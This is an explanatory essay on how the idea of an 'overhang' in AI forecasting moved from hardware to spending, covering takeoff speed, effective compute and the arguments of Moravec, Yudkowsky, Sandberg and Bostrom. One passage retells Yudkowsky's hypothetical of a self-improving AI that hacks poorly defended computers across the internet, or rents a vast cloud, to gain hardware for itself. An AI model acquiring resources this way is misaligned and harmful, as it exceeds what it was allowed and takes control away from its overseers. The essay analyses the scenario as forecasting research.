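# How the meaning of "overhang" in AI forecasting shifted from hardware to spending after GPT-3

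## What is an overhang, and how is the suddenness of a jump measured?

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is an existing excess of a resource that people could quickly put to use once some missing piece arrives. Because a resource that has piled up for years could, at least in principle, come into use all at once, AI might make in months the progress that would have taken years on the earlier trend.

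Forecasters have used "overhang" in two main ways. One is a hardware overhang, in which computing hardware is plentiful and cheap before anyone knows how to write the software for a powerful AI. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, describes a world with enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software, so there would probably be many of them soon after the first. If the software instead comes early, while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI costs a great deal and such systems stay rare. The wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong covers hardware overhang under the name "computing overhang".

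The newer usage followed OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020. In this sense, an overhang exists when the methods for building much larger models are known and all that is missing is someone willing to pay for them. Andy Jones made that case in July 2020 and called it an "AI overhang", but "spending overhang" is more exact and distinguishes it from a hardware overhang.

### Compute, training and takeoff

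Compute is the amount of calculation used to make or run an AI system. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines training compute as the total number of floating point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, performed over an entire training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people also use "compute" for the chips themselves, or for their speed in FLOP per second. It estimates that the largest training runs have now passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), and that a leading run costs about $500 million in computation alone.

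A training run is a one-off calculation. The developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusts it until its predictions improve, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer can then copy the model onto as many machines as it can afford, and each use of a copy costs very little by comparison. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP lasts 100 days, so that its machines perform roughly 10^19 FLOP per second. If one running copy needs 10^15 FLOP per second (a figure assumed for illustration), those machines could afterwards run more than ten thousand copies at once. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) adds an earlier and still larger expense, the search through possible designs, most of which fail.

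Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method gets from a given amount of compute. One way to measure it is to count the FLOP needed to reach a fixed result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, newer methods reached AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times fewer operations, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Efficiency seems to have improved faster for language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year, though the data behind such estimates are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar rate of 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, based on the falling price of reaching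 a fixed score on graduate-level science questions after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

Scaling laws are measured regularities that link a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the compute used to train it. According to *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), a power law in compute often approximates the error well. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error by roughly the same fraction, whether the developer goes from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26. Forecasters therefore measure progress in multiples of compute, which is why the yardstick below uses logarithms. The regularity has held across a millionfold range of model sizes, but nothing guarantees that it will continue. Lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee that a developer will keep a model available. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains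 were in line with the scaling laws.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define its speed as how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, but authors measure from different starting points. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the group expects this to take 1.5 years at full speed. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, starts earlier, at AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. Two forecasts of "a fast takeoff" may therefore refer to different periods.

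### The parts of an overhang claim

Every overhang claim has a resource in excess, a missing piece, a trigger that supplies the piece, and something that then grows.

| | Hardware overhang | Spending overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Resource in excess | Cheap computing hardware | Money that could buy far larger training runs |
| Missing piece | The right program | A decision to pay |
| Trigger | Someone finds the software insight | A result persuades a company or government that a larger run is worth its cost |
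| What then grows | The number of powerful AI systems running | The size of the largest training run |

The missing piece and the trigger are easy to confuse. In a spending overhang, the missing piece is willingness to spend, and the trigger may be a single published result. Keeping them separate also shows where a claim about an overhang can go wrong. The hardware may exist but be busy with other work that its owners will not give up. Or the insight may arrive as many small improvements over several years, each using up a little of the excess, so that there is no sudden jump.

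A simple identity puts the hardware and spending versions on the same footing:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of FLOP in a training run. The third adjusts that number for how efficient the algorithms are compared with those of a base year. In round numbers, $500 million at 2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 10^26 FLOP. If this year's algorithms are three times as efficient as last year's, that run is equivalent to one of 3 × 10^26 FLOP using last year's algorithms. A tenfold gain raises the total equally whether it comes from a bigger budget, cheaper chips or better methods.

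Versions of this identity appear throughout the literature. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the FLOP of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, an estimate they call speculative. They also calculated that if hardware had improved at the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, it would have contributed only about a factor of eight to the rise in FLOP over those six years. Bigger budgets and the use of more chips at once would explain nearly all the rest. Davidson's takeoff model, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combines the first two factors into "physical compute", and one FLOP with 2025 software may do the work of ten with 2020 software.

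We can check the dollar and hardware factors against recent data. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the cost of frontier training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two implies that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch's separate figure of fivefold. The match slightly overstates the agreement, since the chip figure covers only the years since 2023 and the compute figure goes back to 2020.

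In the hardware version of an overhang, the money and the FLOP per dollar are already sufficient. The world owns, or could cheaply buy, far more computing than a good program would need, and algorithmic efficiency is the factor that jumps. The LessWrong entry gives an example from outside AI of how large such a jump can be: a production-planning benchmark ran 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with better hardware accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. That gain took fifteen years, so it shows the size of the factor but not suddenness. In the spending version, the algorithms and chips are already available, and spending is the factor that rises.

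The multiplication is only an approximation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) writes the same relationship as a chain of functions, in which hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. This form allows for methods whose value depends on scale. In experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), some improvements to small language models were worth up to 3.5 times more compute at the sizes tested, while others made the smallest models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. Hernandez and Brown also note that the number of chips a developer can productively use on one problem is partly a scientific question, so a budget 100 times larger does not automatically buy a training run 100 times larger.

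### Years ahead of trend

A useful measure of a jump has to compare it with the progress that would have happened anyway. For example, if effective compute normally grows tenfold every year, a hundredfold increase is only two years of normal growth.

Suppose effective compute has been growing g-fold a year. After t years at that pace it has grown by a factor of g^t, so a gap of factor G takes ln G / ln g years to close on trend (ln is the natural logarithm). If developers in fact close it in T years, then

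years ahead of trend = ln G / ln g − T

Suppose the gap is a factor of 100, the trend is tenfold growth a year, and developers close the gap in six months. The trend would have taken ln 100 / ln 10 = 2 years to cover the same gap, so progress is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 years ahead of trend. If developers instead need two years, perhaps because they must first order chips and build data centers, progress is 2 − 2 = 0 years ahead, so there is no jump despite the hundredfold increase. If they need three years, progress is a year behind.

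The size of the gap limits how far ahead of trend a jump can be. If the trend is tenfold growth per year, closing a hundredfold gap overnight would put developers at most two years ahead, and a gap ten times larger would add only one more year. G must also include all gains made during the interval. If a company multiplies its budget by 100 while chips and algorithms keep improving, G is somewhat more than 100.

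AI Impacts had already counted this way in a search, lasting several years, for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates how many years of past progress a new record represents, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In its example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and now stands at 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The metric in the example grows by the same amount each year, but AI Impacts also fitted exponential trends, and for those its rule is the same as the formula above.

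AI Impacts counts elapsed time from the previous data point, so a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once scores zero. Suppose training runs stop growing for eighteen months and then grow a hundredfold in six, which is two years of growth on the old trend. Counted from the start of the lull, T is two years and the lead is zero. Counted from the end, the lead is 1.5 years. The first count compares the world with the old trend, and the second is closer to what people living through those six months would notice. Anyone claiming that an overhang built up during a slowdown has to state which starting point they use.

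AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress and large if it equals at least a hundred, so a lead of 1.5 years falls far short of moderate. These thresholds suit AI less well, because the group was mostly studying ships, bridges and explosives, where a metric might take decades to double. If a metric normally grows tenfold a year, a ten-year jump would have to put it at least ten billion times above the trend. In a field that moves this fast, a lead of a year or two is already a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to soon make six years of progress (the amount from 2018 to 2024) in two, which would be a lead of four years from any cause, not only an overhang. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters,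 who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

The answer also depends on g, which nobody knows precisely. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year for growth in training compute. Multiplied by the twofold-to-sixfold range for algorithmic efficiency, this means effective compute could be growing eightfold to 36-fold a year. Closing the hundredfold gap in six months then puts progress 1.7 years ahead of trend at the slow end and 0.8 years ahead at the fast end. A faster trend makes any given overhang smaller in years, because ordinary progress would have closed the gap sooner.

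Change can be fast even when the lead over the trend is small. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson's best guess is that getting from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI takes 10,000 times more effective compute. He expects this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. At the trend rate of tenfold a year, the same increase would take four years, so his takeoff is only about one year ahead. Most people would still call three years from partial to complete automation of human work extremely fast.

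Finally, this measure tracks an input, effective compute, so it can miss jumps in what models can do. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, a metric such as prediction error, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world, and warn that capabilities may appear abruptly while performance improves smoothly. For example, language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, without any jump in effective compute.

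## Where did the idea of a hardware overhang come from?

The idea of a hardware overhang predates the term. In the early 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that existing computers were good enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. His student Hans Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy joking that the field was short two Newtons and three Einsteins. This is close to a hardware overhang, but an overhang requires computers to be more than sufficient, and McCarthy claimed only that they were sufficient.

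Moravec came to the opposite view, that hardware was what AI lacked, while trying to make a computer see in three dimensions. His laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time, and vision is only one of the things a nervous system does. For the next three decades, the best-known forecasts of human-level AI rested on his view.

### The hardware argument

Moravec (1998) observed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs tend to improve as quickly as researchers get access to faster machines. If so, a forecaster needs only an estimate of the brain's computing power and a trend line for the price of computing. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the required power in the 2020s.

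Moravec estimated the brain's computing power in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) by starting from the retina, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina handles about ten images a second, each of roughly a million points, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions per second. The last step is the weak one because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina does.

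According to Moravec, the most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and managed a few million MIPS. If "a few" means three, they fell short of his estimate for the human brain by a factor of about 30, or five doublings. At one doubling every eighteen months to two years, the most expensive machines would have caught up between about 2006 and 2008, well over a decade before the cheap ones. By Moravec's numbers, a rich laboratory could therefore have had a brain's worth of computing for a long time with no program to run on it.

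Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, made a similar forecast with less arithmetic. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and largely for that reason Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) presented the singularity, his name for this transition, as one of several scenarios, the one in which exponential growth in hardware lasts long enough to produce our successors.

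The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the same approach in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He used estimates of the brain's processing power to project how long hardware would take to match it, considered how people might then create the software, and argued that superhuman AI could arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. In 2014 he wrote the best-known definition of a hardware overhang.

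In all of these forecasts hardware is the scarce resource, and AI arrives more or less when hardware does. An overhang can exist only if that is wrong. Carl Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, showed where it might go wrong by laying the argument out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so that within several decades processing power greater than the human brain's will be inexpensive.
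2. Once such processing power is inexpensive, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two more decades.
3. Therefore there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

*Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg's blog post about the paper, gives a looser version of the argument: cheap human-level processors by about 2040, human-level AI within thirty years of that, and an intelligence explosion (a runaway in which AI improves AI) by 2070. Sandberg found the hardware forecast plausible. Critics such as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers usually attack the second premise, because having a very fast computer doesn't mean knowing what program to run on it.

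The record up to 2010 gave the critics some support. In their talk Shulman and Sandberg reviewed how far better hardware had improved AI, and in many fields they found the link weak, though not absent. Faster machines had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, and they had let researchers use larger datasets. But improvements in software often brought bigger gains. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, and AI had not become anything like proportionally more intelligent. Sandberg's explanation was that progress depends on rare inventions that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year, he wrote, probably cannot beat a thousand people working on the same problem for ten. If he was right, hardware could go on getting cheaper for decades while the missing invention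 failed to appear, and the unused computing would pile up. (The billionfold figure is less damaging than it looks, since a weak link between hardware and results is also what one would see if the machines were still far too small.)

In March 1998, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out another gap in the hardware argument to Moravec, in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). Even if AI improves with researchers' hardware, it is unclear whose hardware matters. If it is the median researcher's computer, Hanson wrote, we could speed up progress greatly by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the few who remained. If it is the most powerful computer available to any researcher, one rich buyer could move the whole field ahead. Few people in 1998 were planning to spend at that scale, but Hanson's second possibility is very close to the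 later idea that AI progress was limited by how much someone would spend.

### Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff"

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "hardware overhang" in his December 2008 essay "Hard Takeoff". A hard takeoff is an advance in AI so fast that people have little or no time to react. He was arguing, partly against Hanson, that an AI able to improve itself would either stall or quickly rise far above human ability, and he listed several other things that could cause a sudden leap. Moravec, Vinge and McCarthy had written about parts of this idea, but Yudkowsky treated the gap between machines and ideas as a source of danger in its own right. He didn't define the phrase, and he called his own example "a subtler sort of hardware overhang", as if readers already knew the ordinary sort, so the phrase may well be older than the essay.

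The subtler kind of hardware overhang concerns serial speed, the number of steps a machine can take one after another in a second. A processor of 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, so the processor is about 20 million times faster. Because neurons are so slow, anything the brain does in about a second, such as recognizing a face, must take fewer than 100 consecutive steps. Neuroscientists call this rule of thumb the hundred-step rule. The brain makes up for its slowness by doing an enormous number of things in parallel.

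Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel work was a workaround, in which the brain looks up stored answers because it has no time to compute them. If so, a correctly designed program on a midsize cluster of computers could think much faster than a person, even if the cluster had less total computing power than the brain. He wrote that "our computing hardware has run so far ahead of AI theory" that we own very fast computers but don't know how to make them think. Solving that problem would suddenly allow high-grade thought to run at computer speed.

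Yudkowsky's estimate of the excess depends heavily on that suspicion. Moravec put the brain at 10^14 instructions per second, which would take 50,000 two-gigahertz processors each completing one instruction per cycle. Yudkowsky considered a single such processor 20 million times faster than a brain. They can both be right, because Moravec measured total computation and Yudkowsky measured speed on a single track. But if the brain's parallel work is real computation rather than mostly lookup, speed on a single track is of little use, and most of the excess Yudkowsky saw in 2008 did not exist. He gave no evidence on this point beyond the general awkwardness of having to work at 200 steps a second.

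Earlier in the same essay, Yudkowsky described a "resource bonanza". In his example, an AI runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and is improving itself so slowly that it will need another fifty years to make just the changes it already has in mind. It then studies the code of operating systems and routers, finds the flaws, and takes over every poorly defended computer on the internet. Or it could do something legal, which Yudkowsky called "renting a bigger cloud". It might find a service that people will pay for in almost unlimited quantity, rent a huge amount of computing power, and use half of it to pay the bills.

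Yudkowsky assumed that the AI's efficiency stays the same, at least at first, while it gets a few orders of magnitude more computing to work with. In the identity for effective compute, the number of FLOP rises and algorithmic efficiency stays constant, the reverse of a hardware overhang. FLOP also rises while efficiency stays constant in the spending overhang that Andy Jones described twelve years later. But Yudkowsky's AI acquires the computing for itself, after it has begun to improve itself, and uses it to run faster or wider. In Jones's version, a company decides to buy the computing and uses it to train a new, larger model.

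Yudkowsky thought the value of the extra computing depended on the program. With a stupid algorithm, multiplying the computing power by a thousand or more might improve performance only by a fixed amount. He said he would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense by hand as logical rules, even on a computer the size of the Moon. For an AI somewhere between a brute-force chess program and a person, he guessed that 10,000 times as much computing might speed up its self-improvement only tenfold, which would still shorten the fifty years in his example to five. Later improvements to the code would also run on the larger machine, so each would help more and be more likely to lead to another. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding more uranium can start a runaway reaction because each neutron has more atoms to hit.

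Yudkowsky supported the optimistic half of this with biology. Human ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in around five million years, and intelligence doesn't seem to have run into severely diminishing returns. He suggested that a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. But as he acknowledged, the brain's software was also evolving throughout those five million years, so we can't infer from brain size alone what extra hardware would do for an unchanged program.

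The essay also mentions a third kind of overhang in a single sentence, our failure to use existing experimental data efficiently. Here the excess is in knowledge, and a better reasoner could draw conclusions from old results without running new experiments. Yudkowsky did not develop the idea further, but Bostrom later developed a similar one.

### The term settles

Shulman and Sandberg gave their paper at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010. *Why early singularities are softer* states the concept clearly. If software is the bottleneck and hardware keeps improving after it passes "human equivalence", then by the time someone works out how to build the AI, computers will be much better than one human-level AI needs. The longer the software takes, the larger this excess becomes. Sandberg wrote that the builders could then immediately run "many copies (or fast or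 big versions)". He and Shulman used the idea to argue that human-level AI would arrive more abruptly if it came late than if it came early.

Sandberg noted that the missing piece could be neuroscience rather than an insight about intelligence. Some researchers hope to scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it, which they call whole brain emulation. If the neuroscience is the hard part, hardware can accumulate while neuroscientists work on it, and there will already be plenty of machines to run the first successful emulation.

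Soon afterwards, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used a second name, "computing overhang", in a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion. LessWrong's wiki uses the same name. The wiki entry's revision history lists seven edits between October 9 and 13, 2012, and only three more up to the end of 2024, so its current wording dates mostly from that week.

LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines an overhang more broadly than the other texts do, as any situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before because the old ones were poor. AGI is the special case in which the new program needs only a small fraction of the easily available hardware. By this definition, the 43,000-fold gain in production planning counts as an overhang, even though it had nothing to do with human-level intelligence.

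The entry gives two reasons to expect such inefficiency in AI. One is that the strongest systems of the time won partly by brute force. Chess programs searched deeper and deeper trees of possible moves, and IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at *Jeopardy!*, ran many operations in parallel over large databases. Simply extending such techniques was unlikely to be the best use of the hardware. The other reason is that evolution built the brain without foresight, so the brain's algorithms are unlikely to be the most efficient possible. If more efficient ones exist, an estimate of the brain's computing power such as Moravec's overstates what AI needs, and hardware may exceed that need sooner than his trend line suggests. Neither reason shows how much more efficient the unknown algorithms would be, which we would need to know to estimate the size of an overhang.

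Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea its widest audience and a place in a general theory. He wrote the speed of AI progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so when it is low, a little effort produces a large improvement. In this scheme, an overhang is one reason recalcitrance might be low just as AI reaches human level. Bostrom defined a hardware overhang as the case in which, when people create human-level software, enough computing power "may already be available to run vast numbers of copies at great speed". He offered this as a likelihood to assess, not as a prediction.

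The size of the excess depends on how much computing power the first system uses. Bostrom reasoned that in the short term computing power grows in proportion to funding, so doubling the money doubles the number of copies that can run. If the first human-level AI ran on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would multiply its hardware by thousands, but the same expansion would cost far more if it needed a supercomputer. He thought it quite possible that the first such AI would come from a large project on expensive machines after Moore's law had run out, and he gave this as a reason a slow takeoff was still possible.

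Spending matters more in Bostrom's account than the phrase "hardware overhang" suggests. He expected a project to buy more computing power once its system "proves its mettle" by reaching human level. He thought this might easily add several orders of magnitude, depending on how frugal the project had been until then, and that custom chips might add one or two more. In a spending overhang, too, a demonstration persuades people to pay for more computing power. But Bostrom expected this to happen at human level, whereas in the newer version an impressive but far less capable system is enough to start the spending.

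He also pointed out that the hardware would not stay cheap. If each copy of a digital worker earns its owner $50 an hour, owners will bid for computers until running one more copy costs close to $50 an hour, unless a single project has the technology to itself. A number of copies that looks affordable at today's prices may not be affordable once everyone wants to run them.

Bostrom named two other overhangs besides hardware. A content overhang is a stock of ready-made material, such as the internet, that a system can use once it reaches human parity. He imagined an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a research program of the time that extracted information from 500 million web pages. Within weeks, he suggested, it would have mastered everything in the Library of Congress and would know much more than any human. An algorithm overhang consists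 of improved algorithms that people have already designed and that the system could adopt. He thought this was possible but perhaps less likely.

The forecast of a content overhang has held up poorly. It requires an AI to reach human level without having read the web, or without having been able to learn much from it. Developers have instead trained language models on enormous amounts of web text from the beginning, so the models used up much of this excess early on. The same objection applies to hardware. If more computing makes a system better, its developers have every reason to use it before the system reaches human level. They would leave a large excess only if they lacked the money or did not know that more computing would help.

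AI Impacts published its own short definition on July 16, 2018. It keeps Bostrom's idea of running many copies of an AI but drops his "great speed". It also makes explicit that people would have to divert the hardware from other uses, so the excess is smaller than the world's total stock of computers.

### Copies, speed or size

| Text | In excess | Missing | What the excess buys |
|---|---|---|---|
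| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Serial speed of processors | A theory of how to make computers think | Thought at computer speed |
| Sandberg, 2010 | Hardware gains since human equivalence | Rare algorithmic inventions | Many, fast or big versions |
| LessWrong, mostly 2012 | Computing power that poor algorithms waste | Better algorithms | An intelligence explosion, or many more AGIs |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Computing power that a project can buy or rent | Human-level software | Vast numbers of fast copies |
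| AI Impacts, 2018 | Hardware that people could divert to AI | Software for powerful AI | Many systems soon after the first |

In every row, the machines are already there when the software arrives. The rows from 2010 on also share the claim that many copies could run almost as soon as one does, because copying a program costs almost nothing.

They disagree about how the owners would use the spare machines, or don't say. A developer whose hardware can run ten thousand copies of its model could run them all, each on a separate task. It could instead try to run one copy ten thousand times faster, so that the model would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. Or it could build one model that uses all the hardware at once. The choice matters because ten thousand copies of a mediocre scientist would get through a lot of routine work but might never have the idea that one excellent scientist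 would have had.

Bostrom distinguished three ways that more computing could raise intelligence. Running more copies raises what he called collective intelligence, which he thought was easy because it takes only more computers. Running faster raises speed intelligence, which is easy only to the extent that the work splits into parts that many processors can do at once. Brain emulations would split well because the brain is highly parallel, and he expected many important parts of AI programs to do so too. He said only that the case was "less straightforward" for quality intelligence, his term for how well a single mind thinks.

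Yudkowsky thought that size mattered most. He noted that a large human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees don't equal one human. People use large groups to solve big problems only because they can't build one big human, and a thousand scientists who talk to one another are a poor substitute for a single mind that has read everything they have. He admitted that better software almost certainly accounts for most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, so the comparison can't show how much size alone would add.

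## What does a hardware overhang predict about sudden jumps?

How abruptly human-level AI would arrive depends on how far hardware is ahead of software at that point. Shulman and Sandberg based a forecast on this idea in 2010, and Sandberg explained the reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer*.

### Early and gentle, or late and sharp

Suppose researchers know roughly what program to write and lack only a machine big enough to run it. The first project to succeed will probably use nearly all the computing it can afford, on something like a successor to Google's servers or to Sequoia, a supercomputer that IBM was then building for an American weapons laboratory. One copy of the AI will take up almost the whole machine, and running more copies will require cheaper or faster hardware. AI progress will therefore start out no faster than Moore's law, or whatever trend replaces it.

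If software is the last thing missing, a hardware overhang builds up while researchers look for the right ideas, and the first project to find them can use all of it at once. Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence grows in proportion to the fast hardware it gets, so a large overhang would lead to a large, sudden rise in intelligence.

Optimists about software should therefore expect human-level AI to arrive early and the transition to begin gently, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and abruptly. Sandberg thought it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity", although many people who doubt that AI is near probably expect one.

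The argument fits in one line of algebra. Let H be the year in which a project can first afford the hardware to run one human-level AI, and S the year in which someone knows how to write it. AI arrives in whichever year is later. If that is S, and the price of computing halves every h years, then on the day the software works the same budget runs

copies = 2^((S − H) / h)

For example, suppose the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and the software arrives 20 years after a given budget could first run one copy of it. The price will have halved eight times by then, so the same budget will run 2^8 = 256 copies.

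| Years since one copy became affordable | Copies if the software was ready from the start | Copies if the software comes 20 years late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 0 |
| 15 | 64 | 0 |
| 20 | 256 | 256 |
| 25 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

From year 20 the two columns are the same, and people in the late scenario never have more AI than people in the early one. They get in a day what the others got over two decades, without having spent those decades living with fewer AIs. Progress is therefore zero years ahead of trend if counted from year 0, but 20 − T years ahead if counted from the day before the software works, where T, as before, is the time it takes to put the excess to use.

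T is close to zero because software is easy to copy. A company that wants 255 more engineers has to find, hire and train them, but a company with a working program can copy it in minutes or hours, and in this scenario the machines to run it already exist. The company still has to move other work off those machines, or outbid whoever is renting them, and then divide the tasks among the copies. If this takes six months, the lead shrinks from 20 years to 19.5.

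Those years, though, reflect only falling hardware prices. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year because budgets are also growing and algorithms are improving, a 256-fold excess equals only 2.4 years of progress.

Running 256 copies would not necessarily start an explosion either. They would be a modest addition to a research field that employs many thousands of people. The same hardware could instead run one AI 256 times faster, letting it do a year's thinking in about 34 hours, but whether that would start an explosion depends on what the AI can do with the time.

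Sandberg worried about the late case because, after decades of disappointment, most societies would have stopped preparing for it. There would be little time to make the AI docile, and whoever got there first would have strong reasons to cut corners on safety. He was not very hopeful about any of the remedies he considered. Governments could set up institutions to prepare for the breakthrough, but there is little incentive to maintain protections against something that seems unlikely. They could slow Moore's law, though he asked who would want to. Researchers could also try to bring the transition forward, while hardware is still scarce, by working harder on brain scanning and emulation.

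### Two gaps in the argument

A transition can be both late and smooth if H is late as well. Chip improvement might stall, although the optimism of the semiconductor industry's latest roadmap had amazed Sandberg. The brain might also do far more computing than Moravec thought. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, each tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computing power delays H by a little over eight years.

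The gentle early case has its own problem, which became important once neural networks took over the field. Sandberg measured hardware by what it takes to run an AI, but training a neural network takes far more computing than running it. In the earlier example, a developer that had strained its budget on a training run of 10^26 FLOP could afterwards run more than ten thousand copies. So hardware could be the last thing missing, and there would still be a large excess of it after training. A late arrival would still be sharper than an early one, by the same factor of 256 in the illustration, but the early one would no longer be gentle in Sandberg's sense.

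But developers could also have run the previous model in large numbers. Running thousands of copies is a significant change only if the new model can do something that thousands of copies of the old one could not.

### One insight or many small steps?

So far S has been a date before which nobody can build human-level AI on any budget, and after which a modest machine is enough. Suppose instead that algorithms improve gradually, and that each improvement lowers the amount of computing human-level AI would need. Call that amount R, and call the amount the best-funded project can afford C. R falls and C rises, and human-level AI arrives when they meet. There is no excess computing at that point, however late it comes, so the transition can be late and still smooth.

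Even without a hardware overhang, the number of AI copies a budget can run grows quickly after the first one. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the price of computing keeps halving every 2.5 years, the same budget runs about four times as many copies each year. A budget that starts with one copy can run 256 after four years, whereas with a hardware overhang it can run that many in a day.

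An overhang therefore needs R to drop suddenly from above C to far below it. To create a 256-fold excess, a single discovery would have to deliver at least five years of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate. Such leaps do occur in computing when someone finds a method whose number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem. Sorting a million items by comparing every pair takes about 10^12 steps, while a good sorting method takes about 2 × 10^7, or 50,000 times fewer. But when many people care about a problem, they usually find the big improvements early, before much depends on solving it.

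*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, gives some evidence on the size of steps in modern AI. It covers post-training enhancements, which are techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting that developers apply to a model after its main training run. In a particular domain, one such innovation is often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally about a hundredfold increase. At a threefold annual rate, fivefold and hundredfold steps equal 1.5 and 4.2 years of growth. The larger step is big enough for a noticeable overhang, but only in its own domain, whereas Shulman and Sandberg's argument needs a leap across nearly everything a person can do.

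Forethought also cites an analysis of how algorithms in general improved on large datasets over several decades. Close to half of the algorithm families hardly improved, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and about a quarter doubled more than once a year. This uneven progress gives some support to people who expect AI to stall for a long time and then jump, but averages over decades can't show whether a family that improved a thousandfold did so in one step or in fifty.

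Robin Hanson had long argued that AI would come from many pieces of knowledge rather than one master insight. He made this case against Yudkowsky in their 2008 debate, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) published as a book. According to a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the leading gradualist is now the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. That route is awkward for a gradualist because half an emulation might be worth nothing, and all the hardware that had accumulated in the meantime would be available once the neuroscience was finished.

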